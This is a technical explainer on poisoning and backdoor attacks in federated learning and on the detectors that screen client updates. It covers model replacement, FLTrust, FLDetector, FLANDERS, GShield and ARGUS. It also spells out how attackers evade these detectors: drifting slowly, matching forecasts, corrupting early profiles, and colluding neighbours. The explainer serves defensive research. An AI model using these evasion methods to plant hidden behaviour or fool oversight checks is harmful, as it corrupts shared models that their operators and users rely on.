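# Detecting poisoned and backdoored client updates in collaborative training, and when detection fails

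## Collaborative training and the ways participants can corrupt it

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners. Each owner, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a server only the resulting change in the model's parameters, called an update. The server combines the updates and sends out the new shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, coined the name and proposed the method for phones, whose photos and typed messages make good training data but are often too private to collect. Google later used it in its Gboard keyboard, and Apple used it in iOS. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, say a round of training typically involves 50 to 5,000 phones. They also describe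 a setting in which the clients are organisations such as hospitals or banks, usually 2 to 100 of them, that want a common model but cannot pool their records.

Because the data never leaves the clients, the server cannot check how a client produced its update. A malicious client can use this to corrupt the shared model. Gradient-based detectors try to catch such clients by computing a statistic of each update, comparing it with an estimate of honest behaviour (the reference) and flagging the clients that differ too much.

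### One round of federated averaging

The standard algorithm is federated averaging. One round goes as follows.

1. The server picks n clients from those that are eligible. A phone may have to be idle, charging and on free wi-fi.
2. Each of them downloads the current model $w_t$, a vector of d parameters.
3. Client i trains on its own data by stochastic gradient descent, which nudges the parameters again and again in the direction that lowers the error on a small batch of examples. It ends with its own model $w_i$ and sends the update $\Delta_i = w_i - w_t$.
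4. The server averages the updates, giving each client a weight proportional to its number of training examples, $m_i$.
5. The server adds the average to the shared model, and the next round begins.

In symbols,

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{m_i}{m}\,\Delta_i, \qquad m = \sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i,$$

where $\eta$ is a step size that the server chooses. With $\eta = 1$ the new model is simply the weighted average of the clients' models. If each client takes a single full-batch step, its update is just its gradient times a negative constant, which is why the literature often speaks of gradients and updates as if they were the same thing. Training a model on phones usually takes between 500 and 10,000 rounds.

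Clients can also train without a server. Each client takes a local training step, exchanges parameters with a few neighbours in a network and averages its model with theirs. There is no single global model, although the local copies can converge to a common one. Without a server, each client must screen out malicious peers itself, and it has only a handful of updates to compare, whereas a server might have hundreds.

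### Poisoned data, manipulated updates and backdoors

Data poisoning means corrupting the training data so that the model learns something its owners do not want. The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes an early example from spam filtering, in which attackers wrote spam full of words from legitimate mail, and filters that trained on it began to reject legitimate mail. The simplest form of data poisoning is label flipping, in which the attacker changes only the examples' labels, making them wrong. A federated client can flip labels in its own dataset and then follow the training procedure exactly.

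A client can also manipulate its update directly, an attack called model poisoning. It runs the training software on its own machine, so it can send any d numbers it likes. For instance, it might multiply its update by 100 to outweigh everyone else's. Since every poisoned dataset produces some update, Avent and colleagues treated data poisoning as a special case of model poisoning. They conjectured that model poisoning is strictly more powerful, but knew of no formal proof.

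A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input carries a chosen feature, the trigger. NIST credits BadNets, a 2017 project, with the first backdoor poisoning attack. The attackers pasted a small patch onto some training images and changed their labels to a target class, and the classifier then put any image with the patch into that class. A trigger can also be a feature that occurs naturally in the input. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) made an image classifier label green cars as birds and a word predictor finish certain sentences with a word of the attacker's choice.

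The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. *CRFL* (2021), a paper on provable defences, describes a backdoor attacker's goal as a high success rate on these inputs and normal behaviour on clean ones. Testing the model's accuracy on clean inputs will therefore not reveal a backdoor that meets this goal. Attacks that only wreck the model are easier to notice because its accuracy falls.

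An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data or by manipulating the update, and manipulating the update takes far fewer malicious clients. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed 8 malicious clients to reach 50% success by manipulating updates, compared with 400 by poisoning the data alone.

How realistic this threat is depends on who the clients are, and the literature disagrees about it. Avent and colleagues note that one malicious client may be insignificant among millions of phones but could have enormous impact among a few organisations. *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) accepts only data poisoning as a plausible threat among organisations, because manipulating updates would require someone to break into a bank or hospital with professionally maintained software, or the organisation to breach its contract. That argument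 is about how likely an attack is, and it is weaker where the clients are competitors with money at stake.

All these attackers change what they send. Other adversaries only read updates, such as a curious server that tries to reconstruct a client's private data from an update it received during normal training. This passive leakage doesn't alter any updates, so a detector that looks for malicious updates cannot catch it.

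### Why plain averaging fails

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that averaging cannot tolerate even one client that sends arbitrary values. (Computer scientists call such a participant Byzantine.) The proof takes a line. Suppose that the server computes any weighted sum of the vectors it receives,

$$F = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i V_i,$$

with no weight equal to zero. Let U be whatever result the attacker wants. If the attacker is client n, it sends

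$$V_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\left(U - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \lambda_i V_i\right),$$

and the sum comes out as exactly U.

In an example with ten clients, each with a weight of 1/10, and a model with a single parameter, nine honest clients send 1. The attacker can make the average −1 by sending 10 × (−1) − 9 = −19. The total is then 9 − 19 = −10, so the average is −1 and the model moves as far as the honest updates would move it, but in the opposite direction. Adding honest clients does not prevent this, because the attacker can send a number of larger magnitude. Weighting clients by dataset size does not prevent it either, because the result holds for any non-zero weights.

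The proof assumes the attacker knows everything the others send, which a real client rarely would. It also puts no limit on the size of the malicious vector, and −19 among nine 1s is easy to spot. An attacker who sent −1 to look less odd would only pull the average down to 0.8. Blanchard and colleagues note that the server could cancel the attack by setting the attacker's weight to zero, but that this "requires means to detect which worker is Byzantine". They instead replaced averaging with Krum, a rule that selects the single update closest to its neighbours.

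### What the server can inspect

The server receives a vector of d numbers from each client, where d was 2.7 million for the image classifier that Bagdasaryan and colleagues attacked. It can measure the vector's length and compare its direction with those of the other clients' vectors. If the server has its own test data, it can also add the update to the current model and check whether the result still works. It can track clients over time if they are organisations that take part in every round. It mostly cannot track phones, because a phone will probably take part only once in training a given model and the server cannot address it individually.

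The server cannot see a client's examples, labels or training run. Bagdasaryan and colleagues assume an attacker that controls all of these on its own device, can edit the trained parameters before sending them, and can change its method from round to round. They observe that existing frameworks do not verify that a client has trained correctly. Accidental faults are hidden from the server too. Avent and colleagues note that it cannot directly detect a bug that inverts the pixels of every image on some phones.

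The server may not be able to see even the individual updates. Many systems protect clients' privacy from the server with secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the combined update, so a detector that scores clients one by one has no input.

### How honest clients differ

Honest clients send different updates because their data differ, which makes malicious updates harder to detect. Data are IID (independent and identically distributed) when every example is drawn independently from the same distribution. Federated data are usually heterogeneous, or non-IID, meaning that each client's examples come from that client's own distribution.

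Avent and colleagues list ways that clients' data can differ. Clients may hold different mixes of labels (kangaroos are found only in Australia or in zoos). Things with the same label may look different, as parked cars do in places with snow, and the same text may appear in different handwriting. People may also label the same thing differently, as when judging the sentiment of a sentence. Some clients have far more data than others. Any of these differences can make an honest update unlike the rest, so a detector that flags unusual updates will also flag honest clients whose data is unusual.

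Researchers rarely have real client data, so they simulate the differences between clients, nearly always by varying the mix of labels. McMahan and colleagues sorted a set of handwritten digits by label and divided it so that most clients held only two digits, a split they called pathological. The common method now is to draw each client's label mix from a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over sets of proportions that add up to one. As its parameter α grows, every client approaches the same mix, and as α approaches zero, each client holds a single class. *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification* (Hsu, Qi and Brown, 2019) used this method to divide CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, among 100 clients with 500 images each. In the most skewed settings, the accuracy of plain federated averaging dropped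 to 30.1%, against 86.0% for training on the pooled data. A change to the server's update rule raised federated averaging's accuracy to 76.9%.

Values of α from different papers are not always comparable. Hsu and colleagues divide α among the classes, so each of ten classes gets α/10. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) gives each class the full α, and uses α = 0.5 to represent severe heterogeneity. With ten classes and that α, two random examples from one client share a label 25% of the time on average under the paper's convention, and 70% under that of Hsu and colleagues. Identical clients would give 10%. Anyone comparing two detectors' false positive rates (the shares of honest clients they flag) should first check how each paper defines α.

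A Dirichlet split also varies only the label mix between clients. Some datasets are already divided by the person who produced the data. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) used digits handwritten by 3,383 people, each with a distinct style. This represents real variation between clients better, though the dataset is still small and tidy.

### Flagging, limiting and repairing

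One defense is to flag suspicious clients and, usually, leave out their updates. *FedSurrogate* (2026) instead keeps most of a flagged client's update and replaces only the layers where the backdoor signal concentrates, using the same layers from the most similar trusted client.

Another is to limit the influence of every client without accusing anyone. The simplest such method is norm clipping. The server sets a maximum length M and shrinks any longer update to fit,

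$$\Delta_i \leftarrow \frac{\Delta_i}{\max(1,\ \lVert \Delta_i \rVert / M)}.$$

Robust aggregation, another defense of this kind, replaces the average with something like a median, which a minority of extreme values cannot move far. The last option is to leave training unchanged and remove the backdoor from the finished model, for example by pruning or retraining it.

According to NIST, all of these defences have limits. Motivated attackers can bypass update-exclusion rules by building those rules into their own optimisation. Clipping usually reduces accuracy and does not stop every attack, and many tools for inspecting finished models assume a fixed trigger pattern.

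### The first federated backdoors

When Bagdasaryan and colleagues began, a client that simply trained on backdoored examples got nowhere, because averaging with the honest updates cancelled most of its contribution. Their solution, model replacement, was to scale the update up. Suppose that all clients have equal weight, that $\eta = 1$, and that the attacker has prepared a backdoored model $w^*$. It sends $n(w^* - w_t)$, and the server's average produces

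$$w_{t+1} = w^* + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{others}} \Delta_i.$$

Late in training the honest updates are small or cancel out, so the new shared model is almost exactly $w^*$. This is Blanchard's construction without the term that requires knowing the other participants' updates. The experiments used a scaling factor of 100. A single attacker in a single round immediately raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100%, with no loss of accuracy on the main task. The success rate then fell gradually over later rounds.

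Early results suggested that an update of that size stands out. In *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2018), one client in ten boosted its update tenfold until the shared model classified a chosen picture of a sandal as a sneaker. The server could have detected the attack either by testing the attacker's model on validation data, where it did much worse than the shared model, or by measuring the distances between its update and the others, which had an unusual range.

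Sun and colleagues got encouraging results by limiting only the length of updates. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a length below 2. Clipping at 3 stopped an attacker who knew the limit and took part in every round alongside 29 honest clients, and it had almost no effect on the main task. Clipping at 5 was not enough on its own, so the limit had to be close to the lengths of honest updates.

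Bagdasaryan and colleagues had already warned that scaled updates "may seem easy to detect" but can be hidden. Federated learning is meant to use unusual data, they argued, so the server has to accept models that differ from the average. They changed the attacker's training objective to penalize updates that look anomalous, and Bhagoji and colleagues did much the same. Attackers have also moved away from relying on a single very large update. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) describes malicious clients that build up a backdoor gradually over several rounds, and presents model replacement as the less realistic attack in practice.

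## Choosing the reference for honest behaviour

A detector flags updates that lie far from its reference, so an error in the reference can make it flag the wrong updates. Suppose five clients train a model with a single parameter. Four honest clients send 0, 1, 2 and 3, which average 1.5, and a malicious client sends 10. The detector flags any update more than 1.75 away from the reference. If the reference is the honest average, the detector flags only the malicious client. If the reference is the average of all five updates, 3.2, it also flags the honest clients that sent 0 and 1, so two of its three flags are false.

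The server cannot compute the honest average, because it does not know which clients are honest. It can estimate that average from the other updates in the round, from a clean dataset of its own, from each client's past updates, or from a profile of honest updates that it built early in training. Clients that train without a server can pool what they learn about a shared neighbour.

### The other clients in the round

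The easiest reference to obtain is the middle of the updates that arrive in the same round. The server needs no data or records, but most of the clients must be honest and the honest clients' updates must resemble one another. A detector can find the middle with the usual rules from robust aggregation.

For each parameter, the coordinate-wise median takes the middle of the n values the clients sent. The trimmed mean drops the k largest and k smallest values and averages the remaining n − 2k, where k should be at least the number of malicious clients. Both rules treat each parameter separately, so the vector they produce may not resemble any client's update. In the example above, both give 2 (with k = 1), so the client that sent 0 is 2 away from the reference and the detector wrongly flags it.

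Krum picks one whole update instead. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, write the score of client i as

$$s_i = \sum_{j \in \Gamma_i} \lVert \Delta_j - \Delta_i \rVert^2,$$

where $\Gamma_i$ contains the n − f − 2 updates closest to $\Delta_i$. Krum returns the update with the lowest score. An update far from all the others gets a high score, because even its nearest neighbours are distant. In the example each update has two neighbours to count. The updates 1 and 2 both score 2, the updates 0 and 3 score 5, and the malicious 10 scores 113, so Krum returns 1 or 2.

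Multi-Krum averages the m updates with the lowest scores. With m = n − f = 4, it leaves out the 10 and returns the correct value, 1.5.

Krum, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean need the number of malicious clients, or an upper limit on it, as an input, but the median does not. In their experiments, Cao and colleagues gave Krum and the trimmed mean the true number, which a real server would not have.

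### The robustness coefficient

Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, measure how wrong such a rule can be. Their robustness coefficient is the worst-case squared error of the combined update, divided by the variance of the honest updates. For a rule F it is

$$\kappa^{\star}(F) = \sup_{\Delta_1,\dots,\Delta_n,\ S} \frac{\lVert F(\Delta_1,\dots,\Delta_n) - \bar\Delta_S \rVert^2}{\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} \lVert \Delta_i - \bar\Delta_S \rVert^2},$$

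where S is a group of n − f clients and $\bar\Delta_S$ is their average update. The worst case runs over all possible updates and over all choices of S, because any group of that size could be the honest one. If the coefficient is 1, the reference can lie as far from the honest average as a typical honest update does. If it is 4, the reference can lie twice as far away, since both quantities are squares.

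Bareilles and colleagues show that no rule can have a coefficient below

$$\frac{f}{n-2f}.$$

A small example shows where this floor comes from. Of 20 clients, 4 are malicious, and 16 send 0 while the other 4 send 1. If the 4 that sent 1 are the malicious ones, the honest clients agree perfectly and their variance is zero, so a rule with a finite coefficient has to return 0. But the malicious clients may instead be among the 16 that sent 0. The server receives the same 20 numbers in both cases, so the rule has to return 0 here too. The honest average is now 4/16 = 0.25 and the honest variance is 0.1875, so the rule's squared error is 0.0625, one third of the variance.

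For Krum with an even number of clients, the paper proves

$$\frac{n-2}{n-2f+2} \;\le\; \kappa^{\star} \;\le\; (\sqrt2+1)^2\,\frac{n-f}{n-2f}.$$

For Multi-Krum averaging n − f updates, the lower bound is $4f/(n-2f)$, provided that n is greater than 3f, and the upper bound is

$$\frac{n-f}{n-2f}\left(\sqrt{\frac{n-2f}{n-f}}+\sqrt{\frac{2f}{n-f}}+\frac{f}{n-f}\right)^2.$$

(These bounds use a version of the score that counts one neighbour more than the formula from Cao and colleagues.) With n = 20 and f = 4 they come to:

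| Rule | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Any rule | 0.33 | none |
| Krum | 1.29 | 7.77 |
| Multi-Krum, averaging 16 updates | 1.33 | 4.43 |

Krum does badly partly because it returns a single client's update, so its output can't fall between two groups of updates. If nine clients send 1 and eleven send 0, Krum returns 0. But the honest clients may be the nine that sent 1 and seven of those that sent 0, and their average is 0.56.

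Multi-Krum has the better guarantee, but the two ranges overlap, so the bounds don't prove it is more robust here. Practitioners already preferred it to Krum, although nobody had proved it robust before this paper. At its upper bound, Multi-Krum's output would lie about 2.1 times as far from the honest average as a typical honest update. A detector that used that output as a reference could flag honest clients and pass malicious ones close to it. These are worst cases, and an ordinary round will usually go better.

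The floor on the coefficient rises quickly with the number of malicious clients. If 8 of 20 clients are malicious, the floor is 8/4 = 2, so even the best possible rule can miss the honest average by 1.4 times the typical honest distance, although honest clients are still in the majority. The floor is 4.5 with 9 malicious clients, and with 10 no rule has a finite coefficient.

### Rounds without an honest majority

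An honest majority among all clients does not guarantee one in every round, because the server usually trains with a random sample. Suppose that 20% of a large population of clients is malicious and the server picks 10 of them per round. The chance that five or more are malicious is

$$\sum_{k=5}^{10} \binom{10}{k}\, 0.2^k\, 0.8^{10-k} \approx 0.033.$$

About 3.3% of rounds therefore have no honest majority. That is around 16 rounds in a run of 500, which is at the low end for training on phones. In each of those rounds, the attackers may be able to put the middle of the updates wherever they want, and the model replacement attack of Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed only one round.

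These defences can fail even when most of the sampled clients are honest. If 20% of clients are malicious and the server samples 10 per round, it will draw two malicious clients on average, but more than two in 32% of rounds. Running Krum or the trimmed mean with f = 2 is therefore not enough. Setting f = 4 would be safer, but it raises the floor on the coefficient from 0.33 to 2. Sampling more clients is a better remedy. With 50 per round, the chance that half or more are malicious drops to about two in a million.

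### A clean dataset at the server

A server with some trustworthy data does not need most clients to be honest. In FLTrust, a method that Cao and colleagues propose, the server collects a small clean dataset of about 100 examples, called the root dataset. The operator can pay people to label the data or ask employees to produce it, as Google did by having staff type on Gboard.

1. The server trains the current model on the root dataset, exactly as a client would, and obtains its own update $\Delta_0$.
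2. It gives each client a trust score, the cosine of the angle between the client's update and $\Delta_0$, with negative values set to zero:

$$\mathrm{TS}_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\langle \Delta_i, \Delta_0\rangle}{\lVert \Delta_i\rVert\,\lVert \Delta_0\rVert}\right).$$

3. It rescales every client's update to the length of $\Delta_0$.
4. It averages the rescaled updates, weighting each by its trust score:

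$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\sum_{j}\mathrm{TS}_j}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{TS}_i\,\frac{\lVert \Delta_0\rVert}{\lVert \Delta_i\rVert}\,\Delta_i.$$

FLTrust excludes clients that score zero and weights the rest in proportion to their scores. For example, suppose $\Delta_0$ is (1, 0). A client that sends (−100, 0) scores zero. A client that sends (60, 80) scores 0.6, and the server shrinks its update to (0.6, 0.8). If the only other client with a positive score sends (0.8, 0.6), which scores 0.8, the client with the oversized update still gets 43% of the weight. Shrinking the update doesn't change its direction, so it still shifts the second parameter.

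In the main experiments, 20% of the clients were malicious. On CIFAR-10, FLTrust had an error rate of 20% under an attack designed against it, compared with 16% for plain averaging without an attacker. A backdoor attack with scaled updates succeeded on at most 3% of triggered inputs on each of the six datasets. FLTrust also still worked when 40% to 60% of the clients were malicious, depending on the dataset. The root dataset was large enough to serve as a reference, though too small to train a good model by itself. On handwritten digits, the model trained only on the root dataset had an error rate of 21%, compared with 5% when the clients' updates were used too.

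The root dataset must be clean, and it must resemble the clients' data. By default, Cao and colleagues drew it at random from the clients' own pooled training examples, which a real server cannot do. They also tested root datasets with too many examples of one class. The CIFAR-10 error rates were:

| Share of root examples from one class | No attack | Attack designed against FLTrust |
|---|---|---|
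| 10% (balanced) | 18% | 20% |
| 40% | 18% | 27% |
| 60% | 21% | 68% |
| 80% | 90% | 90% |

With ten classes, random guessing gives an error rate of 90%. At the 80% setting, the model failed even without an attacker because the server was comparing honest clients' updates with the wrong direction. At the 60% setting, it performed almost normally until it was attacked, so a good result without attackers does not show that the root dataset is adequate. Tolerance varies by task. When the task was recognising activities such as walking from phone sensors, the error rate under the same attack was only 9% at the 60% setting.

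Cao and colleagues also prove an error bound that holds for any number of malicious clients. The bound assumes a strongly convex loss, which neural networks do not have. It also assumes that all the clients' data and the root data come from the same distribution, which excludes heterogeneous data. To build a representative root dataset for heterogeneous clients, an operator needs to know what their data look like, and federated learning is largely meant to make that unnecessary. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that FLTrust may fail if an insider poisons the root dataset or the operator collects it from the internet.

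### Each client's own past

A client with unusual data will send unusual updates round after round. A detector can allow for this by comparing the client with its own past updates, but not by comparing it with other clients. Comparing a client with its past works only if the server can recognise the same client in many rounds and honest clients change more predictably than malicious ones.

FLDetector (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known detector of this type. According to *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025), it assumes that honest clients follow the training algorithm on their own data, while malicious clients craft models that are inconsistent across rounds.

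A client's gradient can be predicted because, if the client's data stay the same, the gradient changes only when the shared model changes. The change in the gradient equals the change in the model multiplied by the Hessian, averaged along the path between the two models. The Hessian is a matrix of second derivatives that describes how the gradient responds to each parameter. For a model with d parameters it is a d × d matrix, which is far too large to compute for a neural network. *FedRecover* (2022), a method for repairing a model after an attack, therefore uses L-BFGS, an algorithm that approximates the effect of the Hessian from differences between past models and past updates. FLDetector does the same. *Decoding FL Defenses* (2025) and *FedSECA* (2024) describe its steps as follows.

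1. The server stores the changes in the shared model and in the updates over the last few rounds, and estimates the matrix $H_t$ from them.
2. It predicts each client's next update from the client's previous one:

$$\hat\Delta_i^{t} = \Delta_i^{t-1} + H_t\,(w_t - w_{t-1}).$$

3. It measures the distance between the prediction and the update that arrives, $\lVert \hat\Delta_i^{t} - \Delta_i^{t}\rVert$, and averages this over recent rounds to get a suspicion score. The tests in *FedSECA* used ten rounds.
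4. It applies the gap statistic, a method for estimating how many clusters a set of numbers forms. If the scores form one cluster, it flags nobody. If they form more, it splits them in two with k-means clustering and flags the clients in the cluster with the higher scores.

The server uses one matrix for all clients, although clients with different data have different Hessians. Gabrielli, Belli and colleagues argue in *Securing Federated Learning against Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks* that this makes FLDetector unsuitable for highly heterogeneous data. A client can also be consistent with its past updates without behaving honestly. If it trains correctly on wrong labels, it computes real gradients of a smooth loss, so its updates can be as consistent as any other client's.

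Gabrielli and colleagues propose another history-based filter, FLANDERS. The server arranges the clients' models as the columns of a matrix $\Theta_t$ and forecasts the next matrix from the last one:

$$\hat\Theta_t = A\,\Theta_{t-1}\,B.$$

The matrix A captures how parameters depend on one another, and B captures how clients depend on one another. The server fits both to recent rounds by least squares, holding one fixed while it solves for the other and alternating until they converge. A has one row and one column per parameter, so the server tracks only 500 randomly chosen parameters. A client's anomaly score is the distance between its forecast model and its actual model, and the server keeps the k clients with the lowest scores.

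Three cases need special treatment. In the first round there is no history, so the server uses a robust rule such as Krum. If a client has no recent history, the server measures the distance of the client's model from the current shared model instead. When the server flags a client, it replaces that client's model in the records with an earlier one or with the shared model before refitting the forecast. Without this step, a client that sent similar poisoned models twice in a row would match its own record, and its score would fall.

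Gabrielli and colleagues tested whether honest clients are more predictable by tracking one honest and one malicious client for 50 rounds on handwritten digits. Under all four attacks, consecutive models from the honest client shared more information than the malicious client's did. They then ran FLANDERS with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. It had perfect precision and recall against three of the attacks. Against the fourth, which optimises the malicious models to push the shared model off course, both fell to 13% on handwritten digits, below the 20% expected from flagging 20 clients at random.

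Precision equals recall in all of these results, which happens when a filter removes exactly as many clients as are malicious. A server that has to guess k would not get this benefit. The tests also included all 100 clients in every round, so every client always had a history. When the clients are phones, the same one rarely appears in consecutive rounds, and Gabrielli and colleagues concede that FLANDERS then becomes similar to Multi-Krum, comparing updates with the last shared model.

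An attacker can also exploit the history by changing its updates slowly. Suppose a detector tolerates a deviation of 0.5 from its prediction, and a malicious client shifts its update by a further 0.4 in each round. Each prediction starts from the client's previous update, so the deviation is always 0.4. After 25 rounds, the update is 10 away from its honest value, but the suspicion score is still 0.4. Averaging the score over more rounds doesn't help, and neither does replacing flagged models in the records, because the detector never flagged this client.

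An attacker that can compute the forecast doesn't need to be slow. Gabrielli and colleagues tested attackers that knew which 500 parameters the server tracked and submitted the forecast values for them. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 10% with FLANDERS and 25% with plain averaging, so the filter made the damage worse. It selected the malicious models because they matched the forecast better than the honest ones did. Attackers that had to guess the tracked parameters did little harm.

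### A profile from the first rounds

A fixed profile of honest updates would prevent this kind of drift, because later updates cannot change it. Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2025), in *GShield*, build one during an initial period of "safe rounds", in which they assume that no client is malicious. In each safe round the server takes the part of every update that belongs to the model's last layer and computes how similar these vectors are in direction. It splits the clients into two clusters with k-means, keeps the larger and denser one, and records the mean and standard deviation of its similarity scores. At the end it averages these figures into a single mean μ and standard deviation σ. From then on it accepts a client only if its similarity score $\mathrm{sim}_i$ satisfies

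$$\frac{|\mathrm{sim}_i - \mu|}{\sigma} \le z,$$

where z is a chosen limit.

GShield needs no clean dataset, but it uses attacker-free rounds as its reference for honest behaviour. In the experiments, the malicious clients relabelled one class as another and joined only after these rounds had ended. On a network traffic dataset, with 25% malicious clients and five attacker-free rounds, the model still recognised 77% of the examples in the attacked class, compared with less than 1% under Krum, the trimmed mean, the median or FLAME (an earlier backdoor defence). The advantage was smaller on images of clothing, where the model recognised 92% with GShield and 89% with the next best method.

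Attackers who are present from the start can become part of the profile. Suppose honest clients have similarity scores around 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and z is 2. The server then rejects scores below 0.7, including those of attackers at around 0.5. If such attackers made up 20% of the clients used to build the profile, the mean would fall to 0.74 and the standard deviation would rise to 0.13, because the profile would cover two groups. The server would then accept anything above 0.48, so a typical attacker would pass. The clustering step might keep the attackers out if they form a distinct minority, but Sameera and colleagues did not test this. An attacker who knows about the safe rounds can also behave honestly until they end. This does not corrupt the profile, but the attacker learns what to imitate.

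A longer safe period did not reliably help. With 25% malicious clients, going from 5 to 15 safe rounds reduced recognition of the attacked class from 77% to 62% on the first traffic dataset and from 98% to 88% on handwritten digits, but raised it from 84% to 91% on a second traffic dataset. One possible reason for the declines is that honest updates change as the model improves, so statistics from one stage of training fit another poorly. The paper leaves backdoors, adaptive attackers and updating the profile to future work. Updating the profile would make slow drift possible again.

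### Neighbours in place of a server

Most tests in *Your Neighbors Know* (Biswas, Boutet and colleagues, 2026) use a network of 16 clients with three neighbours each. A single attacker gave a backdoor an average success rate of over 60% across the honest clients, and over 80% among the attacker's direct neighbours. A median of three or four updates is a poor reference for honest behaviour, but a malicious client sends its model to several neighbours, and they can compare their observations.

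In their detector, ARGUS, a client that receives a neighbour's model uses a few of its own examples to search for a trigger, a small image pattern that makes the model predict a particular class. If a pattern works often enough, the client asks the sender's other neighbours what they found, and rejects the model only if at least κ of them report a similar pattern. (This κ is not the robustness coefficient.) The comparison works because neighbours who examine a real backdoor reconstruct roughly the same trigger, while false alarms depend on each neighbour's own data and have little in common.

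Asking neighbours for a second opinion matters most when data are heterogeneous. A client whose data come mostly from one class pushes the model towards that class, and a neighbour with different data can mistake this for a backdoor. When clients acted on their own findings alone, they rejected 43.5% of models even with identically distributed data, and 82% with strong heterogeneity (α = 0.25). Almost no backdoors survived, but accuracy was 13 points lower than with an ideal defence given the attackers' identities. Asking the neighbours cut rejections from 82% to 14%, about the same as for the ideal defence, and left the backdoor with a 7% success rate, compared with 18% for Multi-Krum applied separately in each neighbourhood.

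ARGUS requires every client to have at least κ + 1 honest neighbours, so that one can raise the alarm and κ can confirm it. This is hard to satisfy in a sparse network. If a client has three neighbours, κ = 2 requires all of them to be honest, since a single malicious one could protect another attacker by reporting that it found nothing. With κ = 1 the detector tolerates one malicious neighbour, but one false confirmation is then enough to get an honest model rejected, if that neighbour can produce a matching pattern. Because the condition applies to each client's neighbours, detection can fail where attackers cluster, even if the network has few of them overall. ARGUS also looks only for small patches in images, so it does not cover triggers that occur naturally in the input, such as the green cars used by Bagdasaryan and colleagues.

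### Heterogeneous data and nearest-neighbour mixing

When clients have different kinds of data, their honest updates spread out, so some honest clients look suspicious even against a perfect reference. The reference also gets worse, because the robustness coefficient limits its squared error only in proportion to the variance of the honest updates. If that variance quadruples, honest clients are typically twice as far from their average, and the reference's worst-case error also doubles.

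An aggregation rule can go wrong even with no attacker present. Suppose three honest clients have different kinds of data, so each changes a different parameter, and they send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Their average is 1/3 in every position, but their coordinate-wise median is zero everywhere. Krum would select one client's update and ignore the other two. In Cao and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10 with heterogeneous clients and no attack, replacing the average with Krum raised the error rate from 16% to 54%.

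Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, propose a repair called nearest-neighbour mixing. Before applying a robust rule, the server replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates closest to it, including itself:

$$y_i = \frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{j=1}^{n-f} \Delta_{i:j},$$

where $\Delta_{i:j}$ is the j-th closest update to $\Delta_i$. In the example with five clients, the honest updates 0, 1, 2 and 3 all become 1.5, and the malicious 10 becomes 4. The median and Krum then both return 1.5, the exact honest average, where before the median gave 2 and Krum gave 1 or 2.

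With one malicious client among 100, the lowest possible robustness coefficient is 0.01, but Krum's is at least 0.98. Krum's error does not shrink as attackers become rarer, because it still returns one client's update and discards the rest. The median has a similar problem. Allouah and colleagues prove that mixing reduces the coefficients of these rules to the order of f/n, which is optimal up to a constant factor. An earlier method, bucketing, instead averages randomly chosen groups of updates. It also reduces the variance on average, but an unlucky grouping can produce a poor result.

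Mixing cannot remove the error that heterogeneity itself causes. Allouah and colleagues describe heterogeneity by a number $G^2$, an upper limit on the average squared distance between the honest clients' gradients and their mean. After T rounds of training with a robust rule, they show that the squared gradient of the honest clients' average loss, which would be zero at a minimum, is at most

$$4\kappa G^2 + \frac{4L\,(\mathcal{L}_0 - \mathcal{L}^{*})}{T},$$

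where κ is an upper bound on the rule's robustness coefficient, L limits how fast the gradient can change, and $\mathcal{L}_0 - \mathcal{L}^{*}$ is the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible one. More training shrinks only the second term. Mixing reduces κ in the first, but no method can guarantee an error below the order of $(f/n)\,G^2$, because a malicious client can pass for an honest one with unusual data.

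A detector should use the mixed updates only to compute the reference, and score the updates that the clients sent. Mixing moved the malicious 10 to 4, much closer to the other updates, so scoring the mixed updates would make the attack harder to detect. A better reference also does not bring the honest clients closer together. Those that sent 0 and 3 are still 1.5 away from the honest average, so a detector with a limit of 1 would flag both.

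## Measuring how an update differs from the others

A detector that has a reference also needs a statistic to measure how far each update is from it. An update can be too long, point in an unusual direction or change a few parameters that it shouldn't, and every statistic misses some of these differences. Suppose a model has two parameters and the honest clients' mean update is (1.0, 0.2). Three other updates compare with it as follows.

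| Update | Length | Distance from the mean | Cosine with the mean | Angle | Matching signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.0, 0.2), the honest mean | 1.02 | 0 | 1 | 0° | 2 of 2 |
| (5.0, 1.0) | 5.10 | 4.08 | 1 | 0° | 2 of 2 |
| (0.7, −0.7) | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 56° | 1 of 2 |
| (1.0, −0.2) | 1.02 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 23° | 1 of 2 |

### Length and distance

The length of an update is

$$\lVert \Delta_i \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{d} \Delta_{ij}^2}.$$

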